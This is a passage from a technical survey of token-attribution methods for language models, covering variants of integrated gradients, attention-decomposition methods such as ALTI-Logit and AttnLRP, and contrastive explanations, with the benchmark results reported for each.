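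$$\text{DIG}_{ij}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,\big(x_{ij}^{k+1} - x_{ij}^{k}\big)$$

They require the path to be monotonic. If an entry of the embedding has to rise between baseline and word, it may never fall along the way or go past the word's value, and the reverse holds if it has to fall:

$$x'_{ij} \le x^{k}_{ij} \le x^{k+1}_{ij} \le x_{ij} \quad \text{if } x'_{ij} \le x_{ij}$$

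The search for points starts at the input word and works back towards the baseline. At each step, the algorithm picks an anchor from the words with the most similar embeddings. The anchor's entries rarely all satisfy the condition, so the algorithm keeps the ones that do and replaces the others with values one step along the straight line to the baseline. For example, suppose the word's embedding is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the path has four steps and the anchor is (3, 5). The 3 stays because it lies between 0 and 4. The 5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so it becomes $2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$. The next point is (3, 1.5), and the search continues from the anchor.

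The greedy rule for choosing the anchor takes the neighbour that needs the smallest correction. The other rule takes the neighbour with the most entries already in range.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each classifying film reviews from SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The baseline was the padding token, and the tests removed the top 20% of words. By their count, DIG beat integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.182 to 0.319. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where integrated gradients scored 0.226 and DIG 0.198. On Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa's two scores were nearly equal. Annotators who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred DIG's explanations, though this tests only plausibility.

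The reason for the improvement is less clear. On SST2 with DistilBERT, DIG's points were about a third closer to real words than those of integrated gradients. But across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness and removal scores averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each correlation was computed from only three methods. Sanyal and Ren also tried picking anchors at random from the vocabulary. They measured log-odds, the average change in the predicted label's log-probability after masking the top words, where lower is better. On IMDB, integrated gradients scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of DIG −0.878, so most of the gain evidently did not depend on finding similar words.

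Adding points makes integrated gradients more accurate, but it can make DIG less accurate because each additional point is another word to visit, which lengthens the path. On DistilBERT, the completeness gap grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11.0% with 300. Sanyal and Ren reduce the gap by inserting midpoints between existing points. Three rounds of this cut it from 4.9% to 1.9%, with slightly worse log-odds. DIG must also find the points one after another, so the search cannot run in parallel along the path.

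### Sequential Integrated Gradients: one word at a time

Enguehard saw a different problem. Integrated gradients and DIG move all the words of a sentence towards the baseline together, so the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original or nothing at all. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves one word and keeps the rest at their real values. To score "good" in "the movie was good", the path starts at the same sentence with a mask token in place of "good" and ends at the full sentence. The baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is therefore different for each word $i$:

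$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{i}_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

SIG adds these up over the word's entries and divides by a normalising constant for the sentence. Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's nine combinations, but used the mask token as the baseline for the other path methods too. SIG had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in seven of the nine. On SST2 with BERT, for instance, SIG scored 0.392 and integrated gradients 0.345.

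Completeness now holds only for each word separately. The entries of word $i$ add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$, the fall in the target score when a mask token replaces that word. This is also the leave-one-out score when words are removed by masking. Dividing every score by the same constant does not change the order, so apart from numerical error, SIG must rank the words in the same order as leave-one-out, which needs only one extra forward run per word and no gradients. Enguehard's comparison did not include leave-one-out. The equivalence helps explain why SIG does well on removal tests, and it means that SIG shares the weakness of removing one word at a time when two words carry the same information.

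SIG is slow for what it delivers. With the same number of points, it takes longer than integrated gradients by a factor equal to the number of words in the input, about 25 on SST2. Enguehard found that 10 points per word were enough. At that setting, SIG took about as long as integrated gradients with 250 points and still had higher comprehensiveness (0.373 against 0.352). Even so, 2,000 IMDB reviews took around five days for BERT on a single Nvidia T4 GPU. At 10 points per token, a 1,000-token prompt for a far larger model would need 10,000 forward and backward passes.

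### Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sinha Roy and Kundu returned to paths through real words. They objected that each anchor in DIG depends on the one before, so the path can move far from the straight line and its points can be unevenly spaced. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (UDIG) first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it finds the nearest real words, chooses one by either of DIG's two rules, and corrects the entries that break the monotonicity condition. UDIG uses the mask token as its baseline.

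They tested UDIG on BERT and DistilBERT with the same three film-review datasets. They also tested it on 950 questions from the SQuAD dataset, using a version of BERT that marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. UDIG did better than DIG and integrated gradients on most measures, but the improvement for question answering was small. With the top half of the tokens removed, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742 for UDIG, 0.732 for integrated gradients and 0.724 for DIG.

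UDIG's median completeness gap was smaller than DIG's in every test, but it still ranged from 15% to 31%, well above the 5% limit that Sanyal and Ren had set. With 30 points each, UDIG took six times as long as integrated gradients. With 10 points, UDIG's scores were about as good as with 30, but it still took twice as long as integrated gradients did with 30.

The comparison was flawed because it seems to have changed both the path and the baseline. Its SST2 results for integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren published earlier, which used the padding baseline. Enguehard ran the same methods with both baselines, so those results can separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) after removal of the top 20% of words. The last column gives Sinha Roy and Kundu's results, and the others give Enguehard's.

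| Dataset and model | Integrated gradients, padding | DIG, padding | Integrated gradients, mask | DIG, mask | SIG, mask | UDIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.389 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 | 0.293 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 | 0.191 |
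| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 | 0.280 |

With the padding baseline, DIG's path through real words beats the straight-line path of plain integrated gradients in every row, but with the mask baseline it loses in every row. Plain integrated gradients with the mask baseline also beats UDIG throughout, though that comparison is looser because the two papers used different samples of IMDB reviews. The removal test itself did not become easier between Enguehard's two runs on these models, since input-times-gradient, which has no baseline, scored nearly the same in both.

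For these models, then, the baseline mattered more than whether the path passed near real words. Enguehard also showed that the path does not have to be monotonic, because a more general form of the integral satisfies completeness even when the path doubles back.

### Gradient methods on models that generate text

The models in these tests were small, dated from 2018 and 2019, and either classified reviews as positive or negative or marked an answer in a passage. None of the three papers tested its method on a model that generates text. Most such models cannot use the mask baseline, the most effective fix, because they are trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a model that was trained with mask tokens. It argues that autoregressive models have no equivalent, since they are not trained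 to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Enguehard recommends padding for models without a mask token, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend either padding or zeros, but these baselines had either given integrated gradients weaker results or been doubted by other researchers.

Huang and Chan compared a plain gradient, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients on two generative models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On their corrected sufficiency metric, averaged over five datasets, all three methods beat random scores on both models (0.500 to 0.504 against 0.427 for one, and 0.458 to 0.467 against 0.365 for the other). They also beat random scores on the two datasets that required free text, where one asked for answers to why-questions about stories and the other for short biographies. On comprehensiveness, the three methods beat random scores on average for one model (0.864 to 0.878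 against 0.779) but not for the other (0.490 to 0.499 against 0.499).

Integrated gradients did no better overall than the two methods that need less computation. To save graphics memory, Huang and Chan ran it with 16 points, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues had used, so a finer approximation might have helped. Integrated gradients did worse than gradient norm in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests on Gemma.

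*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also tested input-times-gradient and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at several points between a baseline and the input. In most cases, the paper's own method did about as well as both or better. With six small models and only seven prompts, the experiment is too limited to rank the gradient methods.

Both 2026 experiments used Inseq, an open-source library that scores tokens for text-generating models and offers gradient and perturbation methods through one interface. Captum, Meta's library, works with models written in PyTorch, a neural network framework. Captum's version of integrated gradients processes several points on the path at once, and Enguehard copied this design to speed up SIG. Inseq has a similar setting, which Huang and Chan used to process eight points at a time on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

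Neither library works with every model, and users still have to choose settings. The version of Inseq that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* used did not support the OLMo models, and one of Inseq's perturbation methods failed on Llama. Analysts need the model's weights to compute gradients, so they cannot apply these methods to a commercial model that returns only text or probabilities.

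## Dividing the work of attention layers among input tokens

Attention blocks are the only parts of a standard language model that move information from one token's position to another. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key from each position up to and including its own. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average a third set of lists, the values. A weight of 0.7 on "Paris" just before the model writes "France" does not necessarily mean that "Paris" accounts for 70% of the prediction, even though attention weights look like attribution scores.

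### Why attention weights are poor scores

An attention weight does not account for the size of the vector it multiplies. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, but the first token's value vector has a length of 0.5 and the second's has a length of 6. The first token adds a vector of length 0.4 to the output, and the second adds one of length 1.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight.

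Attention weights also don't reflect the residual connection, which adds each position's existing vector to the attention output. If that output is small compared with the existing vector, even an attention weight of 1 has little effect on the result.

By the middle layers, a position also holds information about tokens other than its own. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the position of "it" may already hold information about "dog", so a high weight on "it" may reflect the influence of "dog". Attention rollout, a 2020 method, handles this mixing by combining the attention weights of all layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) objects that rollout's scores are noisy and are not specific to the output token being explained. It also points out that attention weights leave out the feed-forward blocks, where other researchers have found that models store factual knowledge.

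### One vector per source token

The output of an attention block is a sum, so it splits exactly into one vector $z_{j \to i}$ for each source token $j$ that position $i$ reads from:

$$y_i^{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j} z_{j \to i} + b, \qquad z_{j \to i} = \sum_{h} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ after normalisation, a rescaling step at the start of the block. Head $h$ at position $i$ gives weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$ to position $j$. The two learned matrices $W$ produce the transformed value vector, and $b$ is a constant.

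The split is exact only for the run it was computed on. It holds the attention weights and the rescaling factor fixed, but changing a token in the prompt would change both.

A vector with thousands of entries still has to become a single score. ALTI, a 2022 method by Ferrando and two colleagues, does this with a proximity measure, which is the amount by which the output $y$ would shrink if the contribution $z$ were subtracted from it:

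$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y = (4, -2)$ is the sum of three contributions, $(5, -2)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. The norm of $y$ is 6. Subtracting the first contribution leaves $(-1, 0)$, which has a norm of 1, so the first contribution's proximity is $6 - 1 = 5$. Subtracting the second leaves a norm of 4, so its proximity is 2. Subtracting the third raises the norm to 9, so its proximity is set to 0. Dividing by the total of 7 gives shares of 71%, 29% and 0%. The third vector opposes the other two, but it gets the same share as a zero vector would. In a real model the residual connection also gets a share, which corrects one fault of raw attention weights, that they leave it out.

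### ALTI-Logit

Proximity shares describe what went into the numbers at a position, whichever token the model writes next. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, connected these shares to a particular output token. Their method, ALTI-Logit, uses the fact that the numbers at the last position $n$ are a sum of everything the layers have added there. Multiplying each part of the sum by $U_w$, the column of the final matrix that belongs to token $w$, gives that part's contribution to the token's logit. Leaving out constants:

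$$\ell_w = x_n^0 U_w + \sum_{l} m_n^l U_w + \sum_{l} \sum_{j} z_{j \to n}^l U_w$$

The three terms are the contributions of the last token's embedding, the feed-forward outputs $m_n^l$, and the attention vectors from each position $j$ at each layer $l$.

The attention contributions come from positions in the middle of the model, where information from several tokens has already mixed. ALTI-Logit therefore multiplies the tables of proximity shares from all earlier layers to estimate how much of each position came from each input token. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it receives $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$ logits.

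ALTI-Logit needs two forward runs, an ordinary one that records the model's internal numbers and a specially written one that divides them up. It treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, and it does not trace the feed-forward contributions at the last position back to the input. If a feed-forward block at the last position adds 5 logits to "Paris" after attention has brought in information about "Eiffel", ALTI-Logit assigns those 5 logits to the block rather than to any input token. The token scores therefore need not add up to the logit.

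Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used contrastive explanations, which score the difference between two candidate tokens, and checked whether the highest-ranked words were the ones that grammatically determine the correct candidate. ALTI-Logit agreed with the grammar rules better than gradient norm, input-times-gradient and removing one token at a time. A simpler version that ignored mixing did about as well, except when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

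### Information Flow Routes

Information Flow Routes (IFR; Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies the proximity measure throughout the model. It treats the computation as a graph in which each node is a position at one layer, and each edge is an attention head, a feed-forward block or a residual connection. The algorithm starts at the position that made the prediction and works backwards, keeping only the edges with large enough shares. The remaining graph shows the routes that supplied most of the information. The method needs only one forward pass. To get a score for each token, Pan and colleagues add up its shares across heads and layers.

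Path patching, an older way of finding such routes, replaces internal numbers from one run with those from another, so it needs pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both path patching and IFR. It notes that IFR doesn't need paired prompts but tends to find larger graphs with more generic components.

IFR also treats attention weights as constants, so it gives a token no credit for directing attention to another token. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a passage that mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which name is the correct answer. If that phrase makes the model attend to Shakespeare, IFR credits the name for the vector that attention copies but does not credit the phrase for directing attention to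 the name.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP does give credit for the choice. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, every neuron divides its share of the score, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each input added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x'_j}\, R_j$$

In this rule, $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in neuron $j$, and $x'_j$ is that neuron's output. If a neuron with an output of 4 received 6 from one input and −2 from another, the rule splits a relevance of 4 into 6 and −2. Unlike proximity shares, relevance can be negative, which means that an input worked against the prediction. The relevance in each layer adds up to the original logit, except for the part assigned to constants in the network.

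Attention does not fit this rule, because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. A 2022 version of LRP treated the attention weights as constants and gave all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to the weight and half to the value. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax by a rule equivalent to input-times-gradient, where $s_j$ is the raw attention score for source $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight:

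$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k) \Big)$$

Suppose a head gives two sources raw scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The first score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives nothing, so about three quarters of the relevance disappears. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) justifies this loss by noting that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output is not due to the inputs. But the loss grows as attention becomes more concentrated. With a raw score of 6 instead of 2, the first score would receive only about 0.015, which resembles the saturation problem of plain gradients.

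Dividing relevance equally between the two factors of a product is also a convention. If a network computes $a \times b \times c$ by multiplying $b$ and $c$ first, $a$ receives half the relevance. If it multiplies $a$ and $b$ first, $a$ receives a quarter, although the final product is the same.

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward run. Arras and colleagues showed that it can be computed as input-times-gradient after small changes to the model code. For a product $ab$, the code adds $0.5ab$ to a second copy of $0.5ab$ that backpropagation ignores. The output stays the same while the gradient halves, which reproduces the equal division. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

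Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5, and report that it was more faithful than the methods they compared it with, including perturbation. Because relevance passes through every neuron, the method also scores the model's internal parts. In one case they used these scores to find a neuron that contributed to the output "Arctic", then changed the output to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching that neuron off and others on.

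### Results on generative models

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with both versions of LRP on about 29,000 real sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. For the sentences where the model chose the correct verb, the table gives the share in which the verb's subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
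|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient norm | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Input-times-gradient | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

All three decomposition methods did far better than the gradient methods on the Llama models, where gradient norm was barely better than chance. But ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed. Developers therefore can't assume that the best method for one model family will be best for another. The test also assumes that the model relied on the subject, but the model might have used another clue in the sentence.

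Scores in such tests also depend on correct labels. Arras and colleagues found that Ferrando and colleagues' verb test had counted the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 on the corrected benchmark, where 1 would mean that the verb's subject always ranked first.

IFR was not part of that comparison. Two 2026 papers, by Pan and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, used IFR and AttnLRP as baselines for their new methods, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, on the openly available model Qwen3-8B. IFR had a better (lower) RISE score than AttnLRP on all 13 tasks. For example, IFR scored 0.146 and AttnLRP 0.286 on questions that require combining several facts. The RISE scores for these baselines are the same in both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the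 first.

The two methods were closer at finding planted evidence, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. On the chain of four variable assignments, both methods recovered only about a quarter of the planted tokens in Pan and colleagues' test, whereas Liang and colleagues reported 70% for IFR and 71% for AttnLRP. Both papers counted the top 10% of tokens. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage, which kept the question and formatting out of the top 10% and probably explains much of the difference.

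Both methods explain one output token at a time, so longer responses take more computation. Pan and colleagues report that IFR took more than 38 minutes to explain 5,000 generated tokens on a machine with 400 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Contribution is not the effect of removal

FlashTrace uses the same proximity measure as IFR, and Pan and colleagues concede that it measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target "rather than a direct causal effect". In "The capital of France, of course, is", the words "of course" may contribute a fair share of the representation at the last position, but deleting them would probably leave "Paris" just as likely. When a token is deleted, the model recomputes its attention weights and may get the same information elsewhere. A decomposition with fixed weights cannot account for this.

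AttnLRP does not hold the attention weights constant, but it too divides up the score from a single run, without rerunning the model with a token removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the gap between relevance scores and the effects of removing tokens.

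## Why this token and not that one: contrastive explanations

The attribution scores described so far explain why a single token received a high logit, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". But predicting "are" depends on several things, including that a verb should come next and that it should be plural. Each input word's score combines the evidence for all of these, and much of that evidence raises the logits of "are" and "is" alike.

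In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why a model chose one token instead of another, which they call the foil. The philosopher Peter Lipton had analysed this form of explanation in 1990.

### Cancelling the shared evidence

Suppose an attribution method divides the logits of "are" and "is" among the words of the prompt as follows:

| Words | Contribution to "are" | Contribution to "is" | Difference |
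|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| cabinet | 1.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Other words | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.2 | 5.7 | +0.5 |

An explanation of "are" alone ranks the other words first, with a contribution of 3.0. But they contribute just as much to "is", so they cannot explain the choice between the two verbs. Subtracting each contribution to "is" from the matching contribution to "are" shows that "keys" favoured "are" and that "cabinet", a singular noun, favoured the incorrect "is". These differences add up to the margin of 0.5, which makes "are" $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as "is".

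The margin is the same in logits and in log-probabilities, because softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum. Contrastive explanations therefore avoid the disagreement Nguyen measured between explanations of the logit and of the log-probability.

The log-probability of a single token is itself a mixture of contrasts. Its gradient equals the sum of the gradients of all the logit differences, each weighted by the probability of the foil:

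$$\nabla \log p(t) = \sum_{f} p(f)\, \nabla(\ell_t - \ell_f)$$

Here $t$ is the chosen token and $f$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "are", 0.3 to "is" and 0.2 to "were", and that "keys" has an input-times-gradient score of 1.5 for "are" against "is" and 0 for "are" against "were", which is also plural. The score of "keys" for the log-probability of "are" is then $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.45$. This combined score does not show that "keys" mattered for number and not for tense.

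### Three contrastive methods

Yin and Neubig adapted gradient norm, input-times-gradient and erasure (removing one token at a time) by giving each a new target score, the difference between two logits:

$$D(x) = \ell_t(x) - \ell_f(x)$$

The three scores for token $i$ are then:

$$\text{norm}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} D \rVert_1, \qquad \text{input-times-gradient}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} D, \qquad \text{erasure}_i = D(x) - D(x_{\neg i})$$

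In the last formula, $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with zeros in place of token $i$'s embedding. If erasing "keys" lowered the logit of "are" from 6.2 to 4.2 and that of "is" from 5.7 to 5.2, the difference would fall from 0.5 to −1.0. The erasure score would be 1.5, and "is" would now have the higher logit.

For erasure and input-times-gradient, the contrastive score is the plain score for the chosen token minus the plain score for the foil. This is not true of gradient norm. If the gradients of the two logits are (1, 2) and (1, −1), their L1 norms are 3 and 2, which differ by 1, but the L1 norm of their difference, (0, 3), is 3. The norm also has no sign, so it could rank "keys" and "cabinet" as the two most important words without showing that they push the model toward different verbs.

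Yin and Neubig illustrate the approach with GPT-2, which completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain input-times-gradient usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction. Here that token is "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. In the contrastive version, "dog" counted in favour of "barking" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" did when the foil was "walking".

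### Agreement with grammar

Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is grammatical and "Many teenagers were helping herself" is not. The word "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. They wrote rules to find the deciding word in several types of sentences, then checked how high each method ranked it.

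Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table averages their published results over 11 sets of sentences, for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
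| Input-times-gradient | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The contrastive methods did better than the plain ones in every comparison, though usually by a small margin. Random scores did well because the prompts were only a few words long. The plain methods hardly beat them, and on GPT-Neo, contrastive input-times-gradient hardly beat them either.

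Some individual results also reverse the pattern in the averages. In sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", where the foil is "sketches", the deciding word "this" comes directly before the noun. On this set, plain input-times-gradient scored 0.98 on GPT-2 and the contrastive version only 0.60. A method that always favours the preceding token will score well when that token is the right answer. For most methods, the contrastive version's advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

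Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test on ALTI-Logit, which traces what each layer adds to a logit back to the input tokens. For the contrastive version, they subtracted each token's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the chosen token's logit. They left out two of the BLiMP sets, in which words like "many" show the subject's number as clearly as the noun does, because the model could have relied on either word.

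They added two harder tasks. One has long sentences in which other nouns differ in number from the verb's subject. The other has sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which the model should continue with "Evelyn". The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the sets within each task, with every method in its contrastive form.

| Method | BLiMP | Verbs with distracting nouns | Lee and Evelyn |
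|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| ALTI-Logit, ignoring mixing between tokens | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Using a contrastive target evidently does not fix a weak method. Contrastive input-times-gradient was no better than chance on BLiMP and worse than chance on the sentences about Lee and Evelyn. ALTI-Logit also lost some comparisons. It scored 0.51 against 0.72 for gradient norm on sentences such as "Gerald is hated by the teachers", where the verb rules out "pie" in place of "teachers". The middle column depends on labels that Arras and colleagues later found to be partly wrong.

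These tests assume that when a model gets the grammar right, it does so because of the words that determine the correct form. Ferrando and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 XL, where those words tended to contribute less to the logit difference when the model gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability. But the scores still measure agreement with a linguist's expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

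### Helping people predict the model

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, giving 4,000 answers in total. Yin and Neubig balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 was right half the time, and for each pair they randomly chose whether to show explanations from one of four methods or none.

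| Explanation | Correct predictions | Found useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Input-times-gradient | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive input-times-gradient | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrastive explanations improved participants' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a borderline significant effect (p = 0.05). They had a clearer effect on perceived usefulness, though almost all of it came from erasure. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, participants with contrastive explanations predicted this 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This is discouraging because developers need explanations most when the model makes errors.

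The study also computed each explanation from the choice that participants were trying to guess, so the highlighting could have given away the answer. Yin and Neubig thought this was less of a concern for highlighted words than for other kinds of explanation.

### Foils that need the same evidence

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of possible foils, but many of them may have the same explanation. To test this, Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as chosen tokens and compared each with 10,000 foils in 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then grouped the foils whose explanations highlighted similar words.

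Many of the groups matched grammatical categories. When the chosen word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was the singular noun "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". Similarity of meaning alone would not have produced these groups, because the words with embeddings closest to "she" include "he" and "they".

The explanations also revealed less obvious patterns. GPT-2 relied on words such as "relativity" to choose "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a name or pronoun of that gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced the choice. But the grouping algorithm returns groups whether or not they are meaningful, and the evidence that these groups are meaningful comes from inspecting examples.

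### Removal tests on later models

Yin and Neubig tested models from 2019 and 2021. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive gradients on newer models, including Llama 2, and used an insertion test instead of grammar rules. They replaced every prompt token with a space, then restored the tokens in order of rank. At each step, they recorded the chosen token's share of the combined probability of that token and the foil. A higher share means a better ranking.

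On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the average share was 59.7% for contrastive input-times-gradient and 59.8% for contrastive gradient norm. Plain integrated gradients, which does not use the foil, reached 60.0%. On this evidence, a contrastive target gave the simpler gradient methods no advantage over plain integrated gradients, even though the test measures a contrast.

Feng and colleagues' method, Token Distribution Dynamics, uses the probabilities that a language model gives every possible next token after each token it reads. The forward version scores each token by how much reading it changes the difference between the two candidates' probabilities. If the probability of "are" minus that of "is" goes from 0 to 0.3 when the model reads "keys", then "keys" scores 0.3. One run gives all the scores. The backward version starts with the last token alone and adds the earlier ones one at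 a time, so it needs a run per token. A bidirectional version adds the two sets of scores.

The bidirectional version reached 65.5% on Llama 2. Feng and colleagues also ran their method without a foil, which isolates the value of the contrast better than comparing different methods does. Without the foil, the bidirectional result fell to 63.4%, but the backward result stayed at about 63.7%. Across the five models in the main test, naming the foil added zero to about four percentage points.

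Their method can also contrast groups of tokens. To find the words in a prompt that provoke offensive text, they used a list of toxic words as the chosen tokens and the rest of the vocabulary as foils. On 1,225 prompts known to provoke such text, they replaced the highest-scoring 15% of tokens with spaces. The average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations, as rated by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.49 to 0.20. When they used contrastive gradient norm to score the tokens instead, it fell to 0.24.

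### Finding a foil for a real mistake

Grammar tests supply the foil, but when a model makes a mistake in ordinary use, somebody has to find one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a procedure for finding foils, using 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. Prompts for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

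The first step is to find the first token where the response goes wrong. Four other language models each propose a candidate, and human annotators check the cases where at least two models agree. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct response when it replaces the wrong token. Tan and colleagues also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1. Smaller gaps may be unreliable, because running the same model at lower numerical precision can shift logit differences by about 0.5.

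Few failures met all the conditions:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures | Usable pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

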